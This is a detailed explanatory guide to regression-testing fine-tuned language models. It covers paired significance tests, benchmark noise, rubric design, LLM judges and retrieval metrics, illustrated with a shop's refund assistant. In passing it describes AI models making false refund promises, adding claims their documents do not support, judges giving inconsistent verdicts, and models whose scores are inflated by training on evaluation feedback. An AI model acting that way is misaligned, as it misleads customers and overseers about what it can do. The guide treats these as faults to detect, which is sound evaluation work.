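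The problem is worse for the twenty refund answers that the shop held back from training. Four losses and no gains give p = 0.0625, so with no gains the candidate would have to lose five of the twenty for the drop to count as significant. On a set that small, the team learns more by reading each failure.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Drug researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. The team first fixes a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will accept, and releases the candidate only if the whole interval lies below that margin. Suppose the shop chooses 2 points. The interval from −0.2 to 3.2 includes both 0 and 2, so the test has shown neither that the candidate is worse nor that it is acceptable. Other results would lead to other conclusions:

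| Questions | Lost | Gained | 95% interval for the drop | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 30 | −0.2 to 3.2 | Neither worse nor acceptable has been shown |
| 1,000 | 38 | 37 | −1.6 to 1.8 | Acceptable |
| 16,000 | 720 | 480 | 1.1 to 1.9 | Worse, but acceptable |
| 1,000 | 58 | 17 | 2.4 to 5.8 | Worse by more than the margin |

The candidate in the third row is significantly worse but would still pass, which is reasonable if the team is truly willing to accept a 2-point loss in exchange for shorter answers. The team would need about 11,500 questions to settle the original case if the drop and the flip rate stayed the same. It could also hold the release or retrain.

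The margin depends on how serious a wrong answer would be, which statistics can't determine. The team should set it, like the rest of the decision rule, before seeing the results. A margin on an average also doesn't protect any particular answer. The shop might accept 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 general-knowledge questions but no wrong answers about store credit, and would need a separate rule for store credit.

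### How small a loss can a team detect?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested changes, mostly forms of quantization, meant to make models cheaper or faster to run. They used six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, or 20,282 for the largest model.

To measure ordinary noise, they first ran Llama-3.1 8B again with nothing changed, then with different serving software, on one processor instead of eight, and on an older type of processor. None of this should alter a model's answers in theory. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped, and the score on one benchmark moved by 0.53 points. The tests correctly flagged none of the four runs. The results for some of the real changes were less predictable:

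| Model and change | Drop in points | Items flipped | p, all questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, nothing changed | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating-point numbers | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

The number of flips alone doesn't reliably show whether a model has become worse. One 8B version changed 8.7% of its results with no measurable loss, while a 70B version changed 4.2% and became worse. Kübler and colleagues compared their method with two rules of thumb from Dutta and colleagues (2024). One treats a model as degraded if its average falls by more than 2 points, and the other does so if at least 5% of items flip. The 2-point rule would miss all three losses in the table, and the 5% rule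 would reject the 8B version that had no measurable loss.

A team with several benchmarks also has to combine them, and Kübler and colleagues propose three ways. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every benchmark and runs McNemar's test once on the totals. It works best when a change does a little damage everywhere, and it can miss damage confined to one small benchmark. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulated coin tosses to work out how often the worst of six would look that bad by chance. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into

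χ² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ,

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Two near misses can then add up to a finding. For example, p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 on two independent benchmarks combine to 0.043.

Kübler and colleagues call a loss significant if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. In the worst case this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, though the rate was usually lower in their simulations. Their main claim, that the method can detect losses of 0.3 points, rests on the last row of the table, where the pooled p-value was 0.025, the max-drop p-value 0.046 and Fisher's 0.076. This is fairly weak evidence when any one of three tests can make a loss significant. The evidence for the losses of 0.61 and 0.79 points is much stronger.

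The same rule also flags an 8B version that dropped by only 0.11 points. Its pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two methods gave 0.01. Either the model got worse on one benchmark and pooling diluted the drop, or this is a false alarm. Running many checks at once makes false alarms more common.

A very low p-value doesn't identify the cause of a loss. When compressed to 4 bits, the 70B model fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The loss was much less severe when the researchers ran the same weights in other serving software, and they suspect a bug in the original software. The shop could easily blame its sixty training examples for a software fault like this.

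Few teams can run 25,000 questions for every candidate, so Kübler and colleagues looked for questions to leave out. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, use compute but don't help detect a loss. The researchers ran the original 8B model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing these cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

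This shortcut is riskier for a fine-tuned model than for a quantized one. Quantization makes small changes throughout a model, so it mostly changes answers that were already uncertain. Fine-tuning can destroy a skill that the baseline had never failed at, such as writing in French, and the team would have removed the questions that would reveal the loss. The shop could use the short set for quick checks during training and keep the full set for the release decision.

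### Repeated runs and the advice from NIST

Some of the noise in a benchmark score comes from which questions happen to be included, and some from the model answering the same question differently each time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of questions like them. The report recommends that evaluators state which one they are measuring.

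Suppose the assistant answers 100 questions. It always gets 70 right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its average is 80%. The variance between questions, B, is 0.11, and the average variance within a question, W, is 0.05. With N questions and K attempts at each, the standard error is √(W / NK) for benchmark accuracy and √((B + W/K) / N) for generalized accuracy.

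| Attempts per question | Standard error for these 100 questions | Standard error for all questions like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 3.4 points |

Repeating the same questions quickly makes the estimate of the model's accuracy on this set more precise, but it barely improves the estimate for new questions. The team needs a larger set for that. The usual standard error formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 4.0 points here. NIST finds that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy across similar questions) but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy (accuracy on this fixed set). Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular benchmark when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

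A gate may need both kinds. The refund suite contains answers the shop insists on, so the team cares how the candidate does on those exact cases. The French questions are a sample of what customers might ask, so the team cares about the wider population of questions. McNemar's test, as set out above, suits the French questions because it treats the items as a random sample.

When each version attempts a question several times, its score on that question is a fraction, such as four out of five for the baseline and two out of five for the candidate. The team can average the per-question differences and calculate the standard error of that average from the spread of the differences. Kübler and colleagues also provide a permutation test for these scores. Such a test swaps the two versions' scores on randomly chosen questions, repeats this many times, and counts how often swapping produces a drop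 at least as large as the real one.

Models that reason at length before answering may need more repeat runs. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which the accuracy of such models varied by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. In its simplest form it assumes that

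log [p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly. It estimates the abilities and difficulties together, which usually gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, at the price of more assumptions about the data. It can also expose oddities that an average hides. The models scored roughly 83% on a task about reading small tables and on another about spotting logical fallacies. But they were more consistent from one attempt to the next on each table question, while the table questions differed more from one another. A shop with two versions of one model has much less data for estimating difficulties, so the paired comparison is the better place to start.

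A companion document, NIST AI 800-2, gives practical advice on running benchmarks but still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial version on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide published in July by a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still links to the draft. NIST has also changed its numbering, so the final version of 800-2 could have a different number. The document announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, is SP 2400-801.

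The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing benchmarks to suit a stated objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of questions, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages. It also warns that changes in prompt format can shift scores in ways that the reported uncertainty leaves out.

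The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, and they run each task five times themselves, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails the same tasks, its developers can work on those tasks or keep the model away from them, but if it fails different tasks on each run, nobody knows which answers to distrust. This is a good argument for repeating at least the most important cases in a gate. The shop can ask every store-credit question five times even if it asks each general-knowledge question once.

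None of these repeats measures the differences between training runs that Cao and colleagues found, so even a precise measurement of one candidate is weak evidence of how the next model trained with the same recipe will perform.

### Questions that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A candidate that misreads a passage may answer every question about it wrong, so its errors are correlated and the drop is less certain than those calculations indicate.

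A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between changes within a group. If the shop's 1,000 questions came from 200 passages with five questions each, and ρ were 0.3, the variance would be 2.2 times as large. The standard error would rise from 0.87 to about 1.3 points, and the interval would run from −1.0 to 4.0. The benchmark would be about as precise as one with 455 independent questions.

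The team does not need to estimate ρ. It can average the change within each passage and treat the 200 averages as its data. The same method works for a test suite padded with rewordings. Ten versions of the question about returning a clearance kettle are a good check on whether wording matters, but they are much closer to one independent case than to ten.

### Benchmarks that are too easy or too familiar

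A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score so high that it no longer separates them. The International Network advises evaluators to check for this, and Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that tasks should be about as hard as the best current models can manage. That makes sense for finding the best model, but a high baseline score can help in a regression test, which checks whether a candidate is worse than the baseline. If the baseline gets 990 of 1,000 questions right and the candidate loses 12 of those and gains 2 others, the score drops by only one percentage point, but p is about 0.006 because so few answers change by chance.

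If the questions are too easy, a damaged model may still answer them. A candidate could lose much of its French and still translate "Where is the station?" Easy questions also leave little room to see an improvement, and some of the last few failures may be errors in the answer key. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, made confident and correct agents look overconfident. A useful general suite therefore includes some questions that the baseline gets right only part of the time.

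Contamination occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions or close copies of them, so its score partly measures memory. Steunebrink lists contamination and missing statistical tests among the faults that audits often find in widely used benchmarks for agents. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends preparing for contamination and using statistical methods to compare models.

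When a team compares a fine-tune with its base model, some of this inflation cancels because both have seen the same leaked questions. However, fine-tuning can disturb memorised answers, which lowers the score even if the model is no less skilled. The comparison is less trustworthy when the supplier replaces the base model. The newer model may have trained on more recent web data that includes more of the benchmark, so an apparent gain of 3 points could hide a loss of skill.

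Private benchmarks can leak too. If one of the shop's twenty held-back questions is a rewording of one of its sixty training questions, the candidate has in effect been trained on the answer. Repeated selection also inflates scores, though less obviously. If the team trains ten equally good candidates, each scored with an independent error of 0.87 points, and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner will on average look about 1.3 points better than it is. A statistical test on the same questions does not correct for this.

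The International Network's remedy is to keep separate sets of questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five items for a first look, 70 to 80% of the rest for adjusting the system, and 20 to 30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. It calls failure to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The advice is about adjusting prompts and settings, but it applies equally well to choosing among fine-tunes.

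Keeping test questions secret also helps. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data developers cannot get elsewhere, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It begins with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

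The shop can write private questions from customer chats too recent for either version to have trained on, and run both versions on each new set.

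## How is intended behaviour turned into a rubric?

The shop needs a rubric to compare two versions on questions with many acceptable answers, such as the one about returning a clearance kettle. A rubric is a written list of things a good answer must or must not do, and each item is a criterion.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics used with language models, sorts them by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric produces one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Atomic criteria suit a gate best because, when an answer changes from yes to no, reviewers can see exactly what the candidate model stopped doing.

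### From a policy line to a criterion

The returns manager has added a line to the shop's specification requiring replies to say when a refund is not in cash. A first criterion might be "Explains the refund terms clearly", but two graders could easily disagree about whether a reply does that. "States the 30-day limit and says that the refund will be store credit" is more definite, but there is no correct mark for a reply that does only one of these. The team should split this criterion into two, with one requirement each.

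Each criterion still needs a pass condition. The shop decides that "a month" fails, because a customer could take it to mean 31 days, and that "30 days" passes even if the reply doesn't say when the 30 days begin. It writes both decisions into the criterion, where the grader will see them.

Even a requirement that sounds vague can be given a pass condition. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests whether AI agents can summarise medical research, and requires their answers to sound only as certain as the evidence allows. Medical reviewers already rate certainty on four levels, so Gumus assigned wording to each: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" or "likely" for moderate, "may" or "might" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. The four agents lost this point in 19% to 33% of runs, more often than any other point, mostly because they sounded too sure.

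Like the test suite as a whole, each criterion needs cases where the behaviour should appear and cases where it should not. If all the shop's questions about store credit are about clearance items, a candidate that adds "you'll get store credit" to every reply will pass. So the team pairs the clearance kettle with a full-price one, where the same sentence would be wrong.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every grader. For the clearance kettle it might be: "Yes, you have 30 days from delivery. Because this is a clearance item, your refund will be store credit (Returns Policy, section 2)." If that reply fails, the fault is in the rubric or the grader. Writing it can also expose a requirement that nobody gave the model. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents, which found that a task could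 ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. The shop would make the same mistake if its rubric gave points for citing the policy but the assistant's instructions didn't ask for a citation.

Gumus also ran the opposite check, sending the judge every criterion along with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On 14 of 30 questions, the judge marked the empty answer as meeting the penalty for refusing to answer, because it counted a blank response as a refusal. Gumus reworded the penalty to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 criteria then passed the check.

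The empty-answer check would also catch the easy mistake of writing a ban as a reward. Suppose the shop awards six points for "does not promise a refund that the policy rules out". An empty reply would get all six points, whereas it would get none if the team instead deducted six points for making such a promise.

### HealthBench

OpenAI applied this method on a large scale in HealthBench, released in 2025. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them generated by language models. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

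Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples: +7 for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and −8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A language model, originally GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. If criterion j carries wⱼ points, and zⱼ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, the reply's score is

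score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of the positive wⱼ).

In HealthBench, a reply that does enough harm can score below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the benchmark averages the scores of all conversations before limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion, usually with two physicians to a pairing. They disagreed on 22.5% of the pairings. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader cannot score well by marking everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When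 Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 random examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

The grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician does. This is only limited reassurance, because physicians often disagree. The check also covered only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. It left out the tens of thousands each written for a single conversation, which may be no easier to apply. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, pairs of physicians marked the criteria for 78 cases and agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria worded identically for both.

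Clearer criteria may not remove much of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only about 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The shop should therefore check its questions as well as its criteria. If a customer asks "Can I return my kettle?", graders have to guess the delivery date, so the test case should include it unless the aim is to see whether the assistant asks.

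### HealthBench Professional and the price of a short answer

In 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, report that OpenAI selected them from 15,079. In about a third of the 525, the physician deliberately tried to make the assistant fail. Physicians also wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5.4 grades the responses.

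Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI set a baseline by asking physicians to answer questions in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. The physicians scored 0.437, compared with 0.481 for GPT-5.4 and 0.590 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. In November, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 0.692, using a different grader and no adjustment for length. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) names both this benchmark and the older one, which OpenAI still uses. It adds that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model replies and that their feedback is turned into new rubrics and criteria.

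Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 cases from ClinConsensus, their own Chinese benchmark, and other physicians found that the answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria. This low score is partly a reason to be cautious about rubrics, because a long list of things an answer might usefully mention favours longer answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* notes that longer answers tend to meet more criteria, and HealthBench Professional has a length-adjusted score.

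The shop has trained its candidate to write less, so a rubric full of "mentions X" criteria would make the intended change look like a regression. The rubric should include only facts that a customer needs. Labelling each criterion by type also helps. Agnoli and colleagues did this when they graded Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on HealthBench questions. The overviews earned 38.2% of all available points, but 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. If the shop's candidate loses points only on completeness, the returns manager can look at what it left out and decide whether customers need it.

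Scores also depend on the test set-up. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose company built the system they tested, report a score of 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found that the standard test software passed on only the user's last message, although 115 of the 525 conversations contained a follow-up question. Sending the whole conversation raised their scores by 5 to 6 points without any change to the system. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the grader scored one model 6.4 points below OpenAI's own figure on part of HealthBench, and the paper compares models only on scores from the same grader. A gate needs the same rule, so if the shop's judge changes between releases, the team has to grade the baseline's answers again.

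### What the total hides

Suppose the shop starts with four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the 30-day limit | +5 |
| Cites the returns policy | +3 |
| Has fewer than 60 words | +2 |
| Promises a refund that the policy does not allow | −6 |

The positive points add up to 10. A short reply that states the limit without citing the policy scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it also promises cash for a clearance kettle, it scores (5 + 2 − 6)/10 = 0.1. The rubric works as intended for a single reply, but if 5 replies in 100 make such a promise, each loses 0.6 and the average falls by only 0.03.

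An average score can hide false promises if the replies improve in other ways. Suppose every baseline reply states the limit and cites the policy but is too long, so the average is 0.80. The candidate's replies are all short, but five out of 100 make a false promise. Those five score 0.4 and the other 95 score 1.0, for an average of 0.97. A gate based on comparing averages would show a large improvement, even though the candidate promises one customer in twenty money the shop doesn't owe.

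A larger penalty is a poor solution. It would have to be 40 points to bring the candidate's average back to 0.80, and a single false alarm by the judge would then lower the average by 0.04. If an answer's score cannot go below zero, as in EvidenceAgentBench, no penalty is large enough, because five answers out of 100 can lower the average by at most 0.05.

The team should therefore let some criteria block a release on their own. Anthropic describes three ways to combine graders: compare a weighted total with a threshold, require every grader to pass, or mix the two. A mix suits the shop. A forbidden promise or a missing mention of store credit blocks the release once a person has read the reply and confirmed the fault, while brevity and citations count towards the weighted total.

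Zheng and colleagues have a different complaint about averages, which is that they reward scattered partial correctness. An answer can collect points for minor details while omitting a key safety check. Their alternative gives no credit below a minimum number of criteria. If an answer meets s of N criteria and the minimum is k, it earns

max(0, s − k + 1) / (N − k + 1).

With N = 30 and k = 10, the rounded average for the physicians' answers, an answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, one that meets ten scores about 5%, and one that meets twenty scores about 52%. The eleven models Zheng and colleagues tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% by this measure. The measure is a useful guard against patchy answers, but it weights all criteria equally, so dangerous advice can lower the score no more than a missing courtesy does. Zheng and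 colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Whole-answer scores, criteria and preferences

Weighted criteria take effort to write, and a judge can compare two versions without them. It can give each reply a single mark, say from 1 to 10, or read the baseline's and the candidate's replies to the same question and choose the better one.

| Method | Strength in a regression test | Weakness |
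|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer score | Needs little preparation | A fall from 8.1 to 7.9 doesn't identify what broke |
| Weighted criteria | Name the fault, and apply the same standard to every version | Miss anything nobody wrote down |
| Pairwise preference | Can pick up small or unexpected differences | Only ranks the two replies, so the winner may also be wrong |

The candidate might tell the owner of the clearance kettle, "Of course! You have 30 days, and we'll refund you in full," while the baseline takes four sentences to explain the store credit. A judge choosing between them may well prefer the short, friendly reply, and so might a customer who doesn't yet know it is wrong. Preferences can also mislead over several updates. If each version wins because it is a little shorter than the last, the assistant can gradually drop facts while still winning every comparison.

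A gate should rely mainly on criteria, since they set a fixed standard and identify the fault. Pairwise comparison is more useful for exploration. The shop can run it on a sample of replies, read the pairs where the judge had a clear preference, and write a new criterion for any fault the rubric missed. This advice is based on how the methods work. A stronger case would need an experiment that planted regressions and counted how many each method caught.

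### Criteria that change during grading

Adding criteria after reading answers is normal, but it makes the standard unstable. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). People need criteria to grade answers, but grading changes their minds about the criteria. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they see which mistakes are common. Because the criteria depend partly on the outputs people have seen, any change to the model or its prompt can lead them to revise the criteria again. The researchers also consider the possibility that the participants' criteria would have settled with another hour or two of grading.

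In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had seen the outputs were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. Some themes that experts and lay users had raised earlier became less common, perhaps because the examples had narrowed their attention. The new criteria may reflect better judgement, or they may just fit the outputs the graders saw.

The shop's team could fall into this trap if, after reading fifty crisp replies from the candidate, it added a criterion for crispness and stopped thinking about store credit. To avoid this, it can write the criteria for facts from the returns policy before anyone sees an answer. The graders then read unlabelled replies from both versions and add any missing criteria. The team then freezes the rubric and scores both versions from the beginning. Jarmak's rule that an edited test case is a new case also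 applies to an edited criterion.

### Criteria that affect one another

Even with a frozen rubric, a judge's verdicts can shift if it marks all the criteria at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, compares grading the same answer on each criterion in a separate call with grading it on all of them in a single pass. The two methods often gave different verdicts on the same criterion, when they should have agreed.

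With Qwen3-32B, the largest judge tested, 88.7% of individual verdicts on HealthBench matched, but only 36% of answers received the same complete set of verdicts. Answers had up to ten criteria, and if each verdict independently has an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten will match only about 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, with 73.3% of verdicts and 8% of complete sets matching. Ordinary randomness can't explain the mismatches, since every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a run unchanged.

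Short rubrics have the problem too. On a dataset with only three qualities, each scored from 1 to 5, Qwen3-32B gave the same set of scores to 41% of answers. The researchers also describe a case in which reordering the list reversed a verdict. If the shop adds a criterion about tone between two releases, the verdicts on store credit may change even though the replies have not, which could easily make the gate's result misleading.

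The simplest remedy is to grade each criterion in a separate call, as HealthBench, ClinConsensus and EvidenceAgentBench all do. For the shop's four criteria, 100 questions and two versions, that means 800 calls instead of 200. The researchers' own remedy, SARA, trains the judge to give the same verdicts on a full list as on single criteria. On a set of scientific questions, it raised the share of complete matches for the smallest Qwen judge from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the share stayed at 36%. Even a consistent judge can give the same wrong verdict both ways. For a gate of ordinary size, the extra calls are probably the better choice.

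### Wording that predicts the verdict

Even with separate calls, the judge may not base its verdict on the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by training a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers. They used data from HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and it had graded answers from four other small models. After an adjustment for one verdict being more common than the other, the classifier scored above 0.5 on the standard measures and in some cases above 0.8.

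This result alone is not evidence of a bad judge. Some requirements are harder than others, and a classifier can learn that models usually recommend seeing a doctor and rarely give an exact dose. Even a good judge's verdicts would therefore be partly predictable. Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and ran two further experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers had another model write two replies to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the other experiment, they kept the reply the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped, as it should have, in 16.8% of cases for replies from a Gemma model and 32.2% for replies from a Llama model.

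These failures are much more worrying, though they come from one small and fairly old judge. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed replies and criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although the researchers inspected them. A stronger judge may do far better. The shop can test its judge by pairing each reference answer with a reply that violates the criterion, such as one that promises cash for the clearance kettle. If the judge gives both the same verdict, the team can't use it for that criterion.

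### Frozen rubrics with required evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies in a method called RULERS. A language model first turns a written rubric into a detailed checklist with rules for evidence. RULERS then locks the checklist, stores a hash of it, and applies it to every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages to support its marks. Software checks that each citation meets the rule for that kind of item. Finally, RULERS uses 200 texts that people have already scored to convert the marks to the human scale, because a judge may be consistently stricter or more generous than people.

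The researchers tested RULERS on student essays, summaries, essays by English learners, and short texts generated from data. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Judge and task | One direct score | Yes-or-no checklist | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
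| GPT-4o, student essays | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, student essays | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The gains on essays are large, but the comparison favours RULERS because the other methods in the table did not have the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues also ran controls that gave the other methods the same adjustment, and report that the adjustment does not account for the whole gain. With the Llama judges, RULERS was not the best method for summaries. Hong and colleagues did not test whether RULERS detects a regression between two versions of a model.

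Locking and evidence are the parts most useful to the shop, whose criteria already have yes-or-no answers and don't need converting to a human scale. The judge can quote the sentence that promises an unauthorised refund, and a program can confirm that the sentence appears in the reply. This catches invented quotations but not misreadings of real sentences. A missing fact is harder to document because there is nothing to quote. For store credit, the shop can require the judge to quote the sentence that mentions it and fail the reply if the judge doesn't return a valid quotation.

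A locked rubric can also lose its value if the team trains on it. Developers now use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, as the KMed-31B team did with criteria written by a language model. That team notes that the developers of Cura 1T, a rival medical model, used feedback from HealthBench to refine their training data and choose between models, which makes its HealthBench score weaker evidence. If the shop rewards its assistant for meeting these four criteria during training, it will need to judge the result with questions and criteria not used in training.

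## How is groundedness measured in a retrieval system?

When a judge quotes "You have 30 days" from a reply, the quote shows that the assistant wrote it, but not whether the figure came from the shop's policy. To find that out, the gate has to compare the reply with the passages the system fetched. This is worth doing even when the search works well, because models given relevant documents still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the documents, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

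A retrieval system can fail in its search, in its use of what it found, or in its response to the question:

| Fault | Example for the clearance kettle | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't fetch the right document | It finds the delivery page and misses the returns policy | Context relevance, retrieval precision and recall |
| The answer goes beyond the documents | It promises a refund in two days, which no fetched page mentions | Groundedness |
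| The answer misses the question | It explains how to track a parcel | Answer relevance |

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines the three main measures of the widely used testing tool of the same name. Faithfulness is the paper's term for groundedness. Context relevance is the degree to which the fetched text contains only what the question needs. Answer relevance is the degree to which the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true.

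RAGAS estimates answer relevance by having a language model write questions that the answer would fit, then measuring how close they are in meaning to the real question. A reply about tracking parcels would score badly because the model would write questions about parcels. But for "You have 30 days", the model would write something like "How long do I have to return this?", which is close to what the customer asked. Leaving out the store credit would probably lower the score very little.

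### Did the search find the right passages?

Suppose two passages in the shop's index matter for the clearance kettle, one with the 30-day limit and one with the store-credit rule. The system fetches five passages. The 30-day limit is in second place, and the other four are irrelevant. Then

retrieval precision = relevant passages fetched / all passages fetched = 1/5 = 0.2,

retrieval recall = relevant passages fetched / all relevant passages in the index = 1/2 = 0.5.

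The model can state the limit, but it has no document from which to learn about the store credit.

Two other common measures would fail to show this fault. The hit rate counts a search as a success if at least one relevant passage is among the first k, as it is here. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, which is 1/2 for this search whether or not the store-credit rule appears further down. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) defines "recall@k" as what is called the hit rate here, so a team should check which of the two measures its software calculates.

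Measuring retrieval recall requires somebody to mark the relevant passages for each question, but measuring context relevance does not. RAGAS uses a model to pick out the fetched sentences needed to answer the question, then calculates their share of all the sentences fetched. This is closer to precision than to recall, and it can't detect relevant passages that the search missed. RAGAS also agreed least with people on this measure. *ragR* (2026), which rebuilds the tool for the programming language R, likewise reports larger disagreements with people on the precision of the fetched text. The shop has only a few policy pages, so it can mark the relevant passages by hand.

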